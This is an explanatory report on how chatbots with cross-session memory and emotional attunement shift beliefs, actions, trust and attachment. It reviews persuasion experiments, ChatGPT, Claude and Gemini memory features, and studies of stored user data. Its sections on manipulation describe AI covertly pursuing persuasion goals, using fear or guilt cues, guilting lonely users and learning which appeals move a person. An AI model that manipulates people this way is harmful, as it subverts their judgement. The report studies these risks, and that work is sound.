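# How conversational AI with memory across conversations influences beliefs, feelings and trust

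## The systems and how their influence is measured

Conversational AI systems are programs that reply to people in ordinary language, by text or voice. People use them to draft letters, look up symptoms and think through quarrels, and increasingly for company. Many now have cross-session memory, meaning any mechanism that carries information about a user from one conversation into a later one, and many adjust their tone to the user's apparent mood. Researchers have a fairly good idea of how far a single conversation with a chatbot can shift an opinion, but it is much harder to determine how much memory and emotional attunement add to a chatbot's influence.

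### Assistants and companions

Companies sell general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, mainly for practical work. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion active ChatGPT users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

Companion apps sell a relationship with an AI character. Users of Replika, which launched in 2017, name a character, design its avatar and decide whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. The app grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, reports that 16 companion apps were active in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. Users can set a companion's age, backstory and written "thoughts", and many apps add generated pictures, a synthetic voice and video calls.

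Companion apps and general-purpose assistants are less distinct than their marketing suggests. They increasingly run on the same software, and *A Life of Its Own* (2026) attributes the difference to a companion's relational purpose and the settings that serve it. People also use them in overlapping ways. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant.

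A broad survey can measure how common emotional use of AI is, which studies of heavy users cannot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose systems and only 5% had used an app built for companionship. Research confined to companion apps would therefore miss most of the emotional use, at least in the UK.

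### Why a chatbot starts from nothing

Both products are built on a language model, a program that takes text and computes which words are likely to come next. Training on an enormous body of writing sets the billions of numbers used in this computation, and further training on examples of good answers makes the model reply more helpfully.

When a user sends a message, software gives the model a single text containing the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. The model generates its reply by extending that text piece by piece. It can use information about this particular user only if that information is in the text, whose maximum length is called the context window.

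In ordinary use, the model's internal numbers stay the same from one conversation to the next. Suppose a woman tells an assistant on Monday that her father has died, and opens a new conversation on Thursday. Thursday's text contains nothing about her father unless other software inserts it, either as a short saved note or as a passage retrieved from Monday's chat. An experimenter can therefore switch memory on or off without changing the model.

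### Four outcomes

"Influence" covers at least four things, and a system can produce one of them without the others.

Belief change is a shift in how far someone agrees with a statement. Action is what the person then does, such as signing, donating or buying. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether belief change predicts action, using 14,779 UK adults and real petitions. Participants had to sign with their name and email address on a separate website. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

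Those are few data points, and the eight strategies differed little in the signatures they gained, so a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. A more telling result is that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. Someone who already agrees with a petition has little room to change their opinion but may still need encouragement to sign.

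Trust and reliance are the third outcome, and researchers often conflate these two as well. Trust is an attitude, either a belief that the assistant is competent or a feeling of security with it. Reliance is the behaviour of following the assistant's advice in a decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, argues for distinguishing them, partly because people may trust a system simply for agreeing with them. In the *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) experiment, belief in the assistant's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted whether participants followed its advice, and the link was modest.

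People's reliance on an assistant can also be unrelated to its accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people advice on reasoning questions from assistants that were always right or always wrong. When participants never learned the correct answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

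Attachment, the fourth outcome, is a felt bond with the assistant. Kirk and colleagues measured it mainly by how sad users felt each week when their conversations ended. They also asked about feeling understood, comfort in sharing personal information, and wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions or acting on its advice. The last item overlaps with reliance, which also includes acting on advice. A person can be attached to an assistant and still disagree with it, so a study that measures only attachment cannot show whether attachment makes people easier to persuade.

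### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is using communication to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether the listener is offered reasons they can inspect and reject.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat the process of manipulation as harmful even if nothing bad results, because it subverts a person's ability to reason and decide. But the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off would be manipulative under the DeepMind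 definition, but the Act might well not prohibit it.

One arm of the DeepMind study is hard to classify. The model had a covert goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy, and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants could weigh every argument it gave but could not know that its job was to argue for one side. This looks like persuasion by Simon's test, but it doesn't count as rational persuasion for Akbulut and colleagues, who also require open goals.

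An automated judge that reviewed the transcripts found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 8.8% of the model's replies on policy in one arm and in 30.3% in a second arm, where the model was instructed to use such cues. The two arms did not differ significantly in how many participants changed their views on policy.

Memory will produce more cases of this kind. If an assistant has a note that a user worries about money and begins its argument against a policy with the cost, it may be giving the reason most relevant to her, exploiting that worry, or doing both.

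### How a persuasion experiment works

In an invented example, a thousand adults rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars" on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 47. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. For ten minutes, the treated group talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for closure, while the control group talks with a chatbot about cooking. Everyone then rates the statement again. The treated group now averages 58 and the control group 48, so the effect is 10 percentage points (pp).

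The effect is 10 points rather than 11 because the control group rose by a point without hearing any argument, and the treated group would presumably have risen too. We can call this an effect because people were randomly assigned, so apart from chance, the groups differ only in the conversation they had. The same unit applies to yes-or-no outcomes, where 10 pp means that ten more people in every hundred sign.

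An average shift of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest did not move. Simon compares a shift of about this size to someone who enters a bar mildly against beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control group. In the experiments by Hackenburg and various colleagues, the control group usually had a neutral chat with an AI, so the results measure the total effect of an AI arguing with you. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read cards that leaned towards one side, so their results compare a chatbot with something like a partisan leaflet. Effects from the two designs are not directly comparable.

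Neither design isolates the effect of memory. To do that, the invented study would need a third group that talks to the same persuasive chatbot, but with stored notes about each participant added to the chatbot's context window. If this group ended at 59, the headline figure of 11 pp would be correct, but memory would account for only 1 pp of it.

Detecting a difference of 1 pp also requires a large sample. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 pp at the usual 5% significance level. For an effect of 1 pp, it needs about 6,300 per group, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. This is probably one reason so few experiments vary memory itself.

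When reading such studies, it matters whether they were preregistered and whether the researchers checked who dropped out. Preregistration means that researchers publicly file their hypotheses, sample and analysis before they see any data, which stops them from measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that worked. Dropout matters because if irritated participants leave the treated group, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out of each of four preregistered studies, and that dropout rates differed between conditions in two of them. The AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders when the researchers recalculated their results under pessimistic assumptions about the missing participants.

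### What a follow-up adds, and what payment changes

In the invented study, the researchers write to everyone again a month later. The treated group now averages 53 and the control group 49, so the remaining effect is 4 pp, or 40% of the original. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with the model GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 contest with human experts, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, though that follow-up was not part of the preregistered plan.

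Besides measuring decay, a follow-up can help show whether an effect is real. Participants may click carelessly or give the answer they think the researchers want, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that neither behavior easily explains an effect that lasts for months. A follow-up cannot show what happens when someone talks again the next day to a chatbot that has notes on their first conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the open questions.

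Most participants in these experiments come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so the fee was not what kept them there. Even so, they had been paid to start the conversation, and its subject had been chosen for them. The petition researchers call this "captive attention", and Simon argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

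That objection is strongest against political campaigns, which must get strangers to talk to a bot, and weaker against assistants and companions, whose users come back by choice. The subject matter of laboratory studies, however, transfers badly to ordinary use, where people ask for a recipe or complain about a manager, and usually nobody has instructed the model to argue for anything.

Laboratory participants also have no history with the chatbot they use. Jones and colleagues note that this could bias the results in either direction. Familiarity and emotional attachment may make people more open to influence than a ten-minute experiment suggests, or learning where the system goes wrong may make them less so.

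### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the effects of memory and attunement, and they fail in different places.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which mechanisms are plausible and worth measuring | Whether they operate, and how strongly |
| Tests on models | How stored notes or instructions change the replies | Whether the changed replies change anyone |
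| Short experiments | The effect of one conversation on a belief or a small action | Effects that build up, and unpaid use |
| Long trials | The effect of repeated use over weeks, including attachment | Longer periods, and people who choose their own product and topics |
| Usage records | What people do with the systems unprompted, and how often | Causes, private beliefs and later decisions |
| Case reports | How one person's involvement unfolded, in detail | How often it happens, and whether it would have happened anyway |

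Tests on models are inexpensive and exact, but their results are easy to overinterpret. Some measure whether a model attempts to persuade, which *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes from whether it succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's replies did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds. Even if stored memories make a model's replies more agreeable, the effect on users needs separate study.

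Usage records capture real behaviour at great scale, but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they contain only what users typed next. They also make it hard to separate cause from selection. If heavy users of companion apps are lonelier than other people, the apps may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought out the apps.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to isolating memory and attunement. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the model sought a relationship, whether the conversations were emotional or political, and whether the model had access to the user's earlier chats. Warmth and memory therefore varied independently. However, the trial fixed the timetable, assigned the subjects and used only one model, Llama-3.1-70B, which is far weaker than the assistants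 people use today.

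## What the systems perceive and remember about a user

Products with memory across conversations differ in how they store information about a user and put it back into the context window. The method affects how accurately the stored information describes the user and how much of it the user can inspect.

### From a remark to a reply

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT data donated by 80 users. In one memory it quotes, ChatGPT recorded that a user has "a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions".

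In March, Daniel asks ChatGPT to help him prepare for his annual review and mentions that he keeps putting off job applications because he is terrified of getting it wrong. Besides replying, the model can call tools, which are separate programs it triggers with a request in a fixed format. One of them, labelled "bio", handles memories. The model condenses Daniel's remark into the sentence about fear of failure and passes it to this tool, which adds it to a list kept with his account.

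In May, Daniel opens a new conversation. A small company has offered him a job that pays 15% more, and he asks whether he should take it. The software selects stored information that seems relevant, including the sentence from March, and inserts it into the context window along with his question.

Without that sentence, the reply would probably compare pay, security and prospects. With it, the model might help Daniel break the decision into less frightening steps, urge him to be bold, or suggest that he stay where he is. The note doesn't determine which of these it does. The note also omits the date and the circumstances, so in May the model can mistake a bad week in March for a permanent trait. Unless Daniel checks, he may not realise that the advice would have been different for someone else.

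### Notes, searches and very long conversations

A saved memory like Daniel's takes up very little of the context window, but it goes out of date. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, compares the original saved memories to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. If a user said he was in Singapore and wanted dinner, ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants there after he had flown home.

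Chat-history retrieval searches the original conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a search that paying users can request in ordinary language. The search appears as a step in the chat, and Claude's reply links to the conversations it draws on. In Daniel's case, if the search found the right passage, it could return the March exchange in his own words, including that his annual review was coming up. That would be fairer to him than a one-line diagnosis.

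If Daniel had stayed in the same chat, his March remark would still be in the context window, and the system would not have needed to extract or retrieve anything. This works only until the window is full. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), since November 2025 Claude has summarized earlier messages when a chat approaches the limit. Once this happens, even a single conversation depends partly on the model's notes about what the user said.

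ChatGPT's newer memory combines notes with chat history. A background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", draws on many conversations and keeps revising what it has stored. It can change a note that a user is going to Singapore in July to say that they went. It can also save information the user never asked ChatGPT to keep.

ChatGPT's memory has improved but still makes many errors. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives scores from OpenAI's own tests. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, which still leaves about one failure in four.

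### How memory spread through the main products

OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT also draw on past chats. The new system reached paying users in the US first, in June 2026, and free users were to follow over the next few weeks.

Google was early to let its assistant use chat history, announcing in February 2025 that Gemini could recall subscribers' earlier conversations (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). Free users got this a year later everywhere except Europe (9to5Google, 2026). A UK rollout began on 29 April 2026, and PPC Land notes that the setting was on by default.

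Claude has been able to refer to past chats since August 2025, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan*. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reported that Team and Enterprise customers got memory in September. Individual subscribers began getting it in late October, and free users got it in March 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic replaced a daily summary with separate entries that Claude updates during conversations.

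Claude's memory now covers more than work and reaches more users. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025) described the feature as fully optional and built for work, and told individual subscribers to turn it on in their settings. By August 2026 it was on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic's current help page lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude stores.

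Before extending memory to individual subscribers, Anthropic tested whether the feature could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations or make Claude too accommodating. The company found replies that needed refinement and adjusted how memory worked. Its announcement included no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how common the problems were or how much the changes reduced them.

### What users can see and delete

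OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic and Google describe the following controls. Google's help page dates from March 2026, the other two from autumn 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can inspect | A summary that omits some details, and sources below some replies | A list of stored topics that users can read and edit | Past chats |
| What remains after deleting a chat | Any separate saved memory made from it | Memory entries made from it | The same information in other chats or linked apps |
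| Other data the assistant can use | Files and linked apps such as Gmail | Tasks done in Cowork, Claude's tool for longer jobs | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps, Shopping and YouTube history |
| How to chat without memory | An unpersonalized temporary chat | An incognito chat, or a switch for a single chat | A switch for a single chat |

To remove the note about his fear of failure from ChatGPT, Daniel would have to delete both the saved memory and the March chat, then check his files and linked apps for the same information. He could instead select "Don't mention this again", but that only reduces future references and leaves the source in place. If he turned memory off and later turned it back on, ChatGPT could create new memories from the chats still in his history.

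The sources listed below a ChatGPT reply can show that a particular memory contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that they may not include every factor that shaped the reply. A memory may therefore have contributed even if it isn't listed. Users who don't know that advice is personalized can't discount it for that reason.

Policies on sensitive subjects differ too. By default, Claude does not save information about topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can allow it to, and a notice then appears each time it saves such information. Even then, Anthropic excludes government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status from memory. OpenAI warns users that sensitive information they share can appear in ChatGPT's memory.

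Linked accounts give an assistant facts that nobody has told it. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced an optional connection between Gemini and a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, launched as a US beta in January 2026. Anthropic has been more restrictive with some data. In the US, Claude can read a subscriber's linked bank accounts, but Anthropic designed it not to save anything to memory from chats that use them.

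### What voice and images add

Voice can convey a mood that the words don't. Some voice assistants convert speech to text and give the model only the transcript, in which "I'm fine" looks the same whether the speaker is cheerful or close to tears. Others pass the sound to a model trained on audio, which can respond to pitch, pace and pauses. A model that accepts images can comment on the facial expression in a selfie.

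Scores on emotion recognition tests are easy to overinterpret. Many datasets of emotional speech and video use actors, and observers label the emotions. A high score on such a dataset means that the model's labels match observers' labels for performed emotion. The model may do much worse with someone who is tired or hiding their anger.

In mid-2026, Google gave Gemini Live, its voice mode, access to memories of past chats, according to Android Authority. Something a user typed weeks ago can therefore shape a spoken reply. Google turned this on automatically for people who already used Personal Intelligence.

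Google uses pictures more to identify people than to gauge their mood. To connect Google Photos to Gemini, users must turn on Face Groups (which sorts pictures by person), select their own face, and let Google estimate missing locations. Google promises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". Gemini might therefore be able to work out who someone spends holidays with, even if they have never mentioned it in a chat.

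### What ChatGPT had stored about 80 people

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had stored in memory about 80 participants. The participants used their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to request copies of their chat histories, which they donated to the study. The researchers searched the histories for calls to the memory tool and found 2,050 memories, which came from 65 of the participants.

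Participants had asked for only 84 of these memories, or 4%. ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". If they searched only for English terms, they would have missed requests from the many participants who mostly wrote in other languages. A later study, described below, used a multilingual word list that allowed for misspellings and found almost the same share, so the result seems reliable.

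ChatGPT usually saves memories without being asked, which fits awkwardly with OpenAI's own descriptions. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Other help pages acknowledge that ChatGPT may also save useful details unprompted.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the memories according to the GDPR's definitions. It classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion. Over a third of participants had health information stored, although OpenAI says that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively.

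The 28% figure is uncertain. On a sample of 100 memories, the two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, while the model agreed with them only 74%. The legal definition of personal data is also very broad, covering any information about an identifiable person, so a strict reader might apply it to nearly everything in a list of facts about an account holder.

GPT-4o also labeled 52% of the memories as containing psychological content, and these labels matched the human annotators' 93% of the time. Almost three-quarters of these memories recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14% of them recorded emotions, which is roughly 150 of the full set of 2,050. One recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and wanted more companionship.

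ChatGPT mostly stored what people wanted, and much less often how they felt. Dash and colleagues point out that this matches OpenAI's stated preference for lasting details over passing ones. If a system were used to persuade someone, a list of their goals would probably be more useful than a record of their moods, because it shows which arguments are relevant to them.

### How faithful the memories were

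According to Dash and colleagues, 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. This figure measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, which included memories that ChatGPT had saved earlier, so a memory that repeated an earlier mistaken one would count as grounded. The overlap was 47% with only the message that triggered the memory, and 63% with all the user's messages in that conversation up to that point.

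In a better test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were wrong because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

Other failures occur when ChatGPT treats a request as a fact about the user. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess. Another asked it to change someone's occupation from travel writer to something more interesting, apparently for a piece of fiction. ChatGPT saved the new job, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, as a memory. A wrong memory about music does little harm, but similar guesses could lead ChatGPT to record a friend's illness or a character's politics as the user's own.

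### Rewording questions to reveal less

Dash and colleagues also tried to prevent such inferences. They trained or prompted three openly available models to predict what ChatGPT would store and to reword a user's message so that it revealed less about the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a question about strategies for quitting cannabis.

The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages that had produced memories. GPT-4o rated the new versions less revealing in 94% of cases for models with extra training and in all cases for models given a few examples. Two of the researchers compared ChatGPT's answers and judged that between 87% and 91% of the reworded questions remained as useful.

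This is promising, but the judges only compared the wording, so the test did not establish that ChatGPT would have stored nothing after the reworded message. Some questions also depend on the personal details. A person who asks about a drug's side effects may need an answer that accounts for their age and other medicines, and a generic version of the question would remove those details.

The sample limits how far these figures generalize. Participants came from Prolific, a paid research site, and needed at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly three-quarters were men, two-thirds were under 35, and almost all lived in Europe or the United States. They had also agreed to share their chat histories, and people with the most sensitive conversations may well have declined.

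### Health information in chats and memories

A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), covers countries that the first one left out. It examined 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Zaman and Hoque collected the data in February 2026 and published the results in September. Their sample contained 7,051 memories from 766 users, and ChatGPT had created 95% of those memories without being asked.

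An AI classifier found personal health information in 21% of the conversations and 41% of the memories, but it used a broad definition that included age, gender and occupation. These were the main disclosure in 62% of the flagged memories. Excluding those memories leaves about 16% of all memories, and much of the health information in them concerned diet, exercise and sleep.

The classifier's instructions were also to assume that any symptom or drug a user mentioned was their own unless they explicitly said otherwise. Its outputs are also hard to reconcile, because it counted 41% of the memories as health disclosures but gave 82% the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for text with no personal health data.

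Zaman and Hoque's totals do not show much selection in what memory keeps, although they argue that memory selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnoses. The classifier rated about 3.6% of conversations and the same share of memories as high or extreme risk. Symptoms made up 16% of health disclosures in conversations but only 4% in memories.

Their examples convincingly support a narrower point, that a saved memory can omit when something was true. One memory, with its details changed to protect the user, records that the user "experiences" a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever, without indicating when. If ChatGPT inserted that sentence into a conversation months later, the model could treat a past illness as current. The researchers also found in their own trials that ChatGPT did not always display a notice when it saved a memory.

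Both studies describe the older saved memories, which ChatGPT no longer uses by default. The newer system is supposed to update stale entries, so it might handle the entry about the cough better. But outsiders will find that harder to check. Both studies relied on memory entries in users' exported data, and as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, ChatGPT's data exports no longer include them.

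## Why memory and emotional attunement might increase influence

Researchers use psychological theories of persuasion and friendship that predate chatbots to explain why an assistant with memory might have more influence than one without. Each theory describes a series of causes, and any step in the series can fail to lead to the next.

### Careful thought and shortcuts

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes two routes to persuasion. The central route depends on careful thinking about the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call "elaboration". The peripheral route depends on simple cues, such as a speaker's expertise or charm. For example, one person might come to support a tax reform promoted by the US Treasury Secretary after consulting tax lawyers, working out what they would pay under the new system and listing the pros and cons. Another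 might support it simply because they find the Secretary credible.

How carefully people think through a message's arguments depends on whether they care about the issue and can follow the arguments. When either condition is missing, cues other than the arguments matter more. Most persuasion falls somewhere between careful thought and reliance on cues.

Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions formed by careful thought to last longer, guide behaviour better and resist counterarguments better than opinions based on cues. They reason that someone who weighs an argument compares each point with what they already know, which ties the new opinion to that knowledge. A cue may leave only a single association, for example that a likeable person was in favour. Opinions based on cues need constant reminders, such as repeated advertisements, to last.

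An assistant's friendliness is an obvious cue. If the model is right, friendliness should matter most to people who are tired or struggling to understand the subject, and its effects should fade faster than those of good arguments. The model doesn't predict how much faster, so a fair test has to compare a change caused by friendliness with an initially equal change caused by good arguments.

A weakness of the model is that it can explain almost any result after the fact, because the same feature can act as a cue, count as an argument or change how hard people think. Researchers can narrow down which role a feature plays by varying the quality of the arguments. Suppose that without memory, strong arguments for a policy move people 10 points and weak ones move them 4. If memory works as a cue, it might add 2 points to both. If it makes people pay closer attention, they should also notice the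 flaws in the weak arguments, so strong arguments might move them 13 points and weak ones only 2.

### Tailoring and attention

Tailoring a message means adapting it to an individual in the hope that it will have a larger effect. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) distinguishes three strategies, which would produce different replies to Daniel, the user with a job offer and a stored note about his fear of failure. Personalization, in the narrow sense, signals that the message is for him, perhaps by explaining the offer in terms of a sport he follows, a technique called contextualization. Feedback gives him information about himself, such as how often he has put off applying for jobs. Content matching chooses an argument that addresses his fear of failure, so the reply might stress that the new job has a trial period.

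Contextualization is thought to work through attention. A familiar detail makes the reply feel relevant, so the user reads it more carefully and its arguments have more effect. If so, contextualization should help strong arguments more than weak ones, and the extra change in belief should last. If it helps both equally, or the extra change disappears within days, attention is probably not the reason.

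Content matching can work even if Daniel reads no more carefully, because people differ in what they consider a good argument. Petty and Cacioppo cite an experiment by Snyder and DeBono in which some participants saw coffee advertised as the start of a cozy evening and others saw its flavours described. People who cared a lot about the image they projected would pay more for products when the ads evoked an image, and people who cared less would pay more when the ads described the products' qualities. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) argues that generative AI helps persuaders identify what matters to a person and write a message that fits.

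Researchers have long studied the effect of matching messages to the reader. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experimental tests of it. But many such studies compare a message that fits the reader with one that doesn't, so the difference could arise because a poor fit makes a message less persuasive.

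In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) tried to separate the benefit of matching a message to its audience from the harm of mismatching it. In their first experiment, with 689 American adults, appeals to volunteer were much less successful when they conflicted with people's reasons for volunteering. In the second, with 1,101 people, politically mismatched messages hurt persuasion more than matched messages helped it. A generic message may therefore be the better choice when the persuader is unsure of the audience.

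This matters for memory because stored notes can be wrong or out of date. If Daniel got over his fear months ago, an assistant that handles him gently may irritate him. The theory predicts that an assistant will be most persuasive with correct notes, less persuasive with no notes, and least persuasive with wrong ones. A study needs all three groups to test this. If correct notes do no better than none, memory can only make the assistant less persuasive.

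An older experiment suggests that the benefit of personal details may be small. *Examining the (In)effectiveness of Personalized Communication* randomly assigned 289 people to a generic digital newsletter or one of four personalized versions. None was more persuasive than the generic one, but with fewer than 60 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small or moderate effect.

### Disclosure and closeness

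The psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory in 1973 to explain how people become close by gradually revealing more about themselves. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) explains that, in this theory, people weigh the risks of a disclosure, such as being judged, against rewards such as support. If a small disclosure goes well, a larger one seems less risky.

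If an assistant has memory, a woman who mentions her father's death on Monday can talk about him again on Thursday without repeating what happened. She may then confide more and come to feel close to the assistant. She may also give its suggestions more weight, since one of the mental shortcuts that Petty and Cacioppo list is "people agree with people they like."

If this chain is correct, disclosures should deepen faster from one session to the next when the assistant has memory, and people should become easier to persuade as closeness increases. If memory deepens disclosure but people remain just as hard to persuade, the last step in the chain fails. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes, which gives some reason to doubt even the earlier steps.

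The theory also allows for the opposite result. People sometimes confide in a stranger on a train because they will never meet again, and an assistant that forgets everything may offer the same safety. Cox and colleagues compared a chatbot that presented itself as a companion who would remember with one that presented itself as a stranger who would forget. When the first session was about loneliness, participants felt more comfortable with the stranger. When it was about hobbies, comfort did not differ significantly, and participants enjoyed talking to the companion more.

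That result fits the idea that closeness develops in stages. But people who turn to an assistant in a crisis skip the early stages, so they may least welcome its promise to remember when they are sharing their most sensitive information.

### A record of good advice

Trust can also grow through experience. For example, an assistant suggests a spreadsheet fix that works, then a recipe that turns out well. After enough good suggestions, the user stops checking them. When she then asks about a pension, she follows the advice because the assistant has been right before, although she can't judge this answer herself.

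Trust can grow without memory, since people remember good advice whether or not the assistant does. Memory might still speed this up by making the advice fit better, or by making each conversation feel like a return to the same adviser. If so, trust should grow faster with memory even when the advice is equally good, and users should then follow more of the assistant's later advice, including bad advice. If trust grows at the same rate with and without memory, then memory does not increase influence in this way.

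Researchers need to measure trust before participants receive the decisive advice. *Personalized to Persuade* measured it after participants had decided, so their decisions could have affected how much trust they reported.

A user's view of the assistant's track record may also reflect how pleasant its advice was to hear. Petty and Cacioppo note that people become more confident in an opinion when others seem to share it. A user who never finds out whether the advice was right may give the assistant credit for agreeing with her.

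### Learning which appeals work

A memory system could also record how someone responded to each attempt to persuade them. If Daniel ignored two warnings about money but acted on a story about a colleague, the next reply could begin with a story. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) quotes Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher who doubts that people could adjust this quickly even in one-to-one conversation.

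To learn which appeals persuade someone, a system needs a goal that favours whichever appeal worked, which ordinary memory may lack. It also needs enough data. Suppose a story persuades Daniel 30% of the time and a statistic 20%. If a system tried each ten times and then used whichever had worked more often, choosing at random after a tie, it would pick the story about 69% of the time. It would then persuade him about 27% of the time, compared with 25% if it always chose at random. A system that learns from only one person's history is therefore likely to gain little. It could learn much more by pooling the records of millions of users, but those would mostly show what works on people like Daniel rather than on Daniel himself.

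If a system learns how to influence a particular user, its attempts to influence that user should succeed more often over time, and the improvement should be larger when it uses that user's record than when it uses a stranger's. If a stranger's record works just as well, the system has learned about people in general.

### Repeated contact, liking and wanting

Most persuasive effects fade, but another conversation can renew them. Suppose a monthly conversation raises someone's support for a policy by 10 points, and 40% of the total shift remains by the next one. The shift is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off just below 17. This assumes that every conversation is as effective as the first, which seems unlikely if the AI runs out of new arguments.

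Memory could make an assistant more persuasive by letting it skip arguments that failed and return to those the user accepted. If so, an assistant with memory should be no more persuasive than one without it in the first conversation, when it has nothing stored, but more persuasive from the second conversation on. This explanation fails if repeated conversations move people no further from their original opinion than a single conversation does.

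The chain also depends on people returning to the AI. Research on motivation distinguishes "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually occur together, but they can diverge with repeated exposure. For example, a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure.

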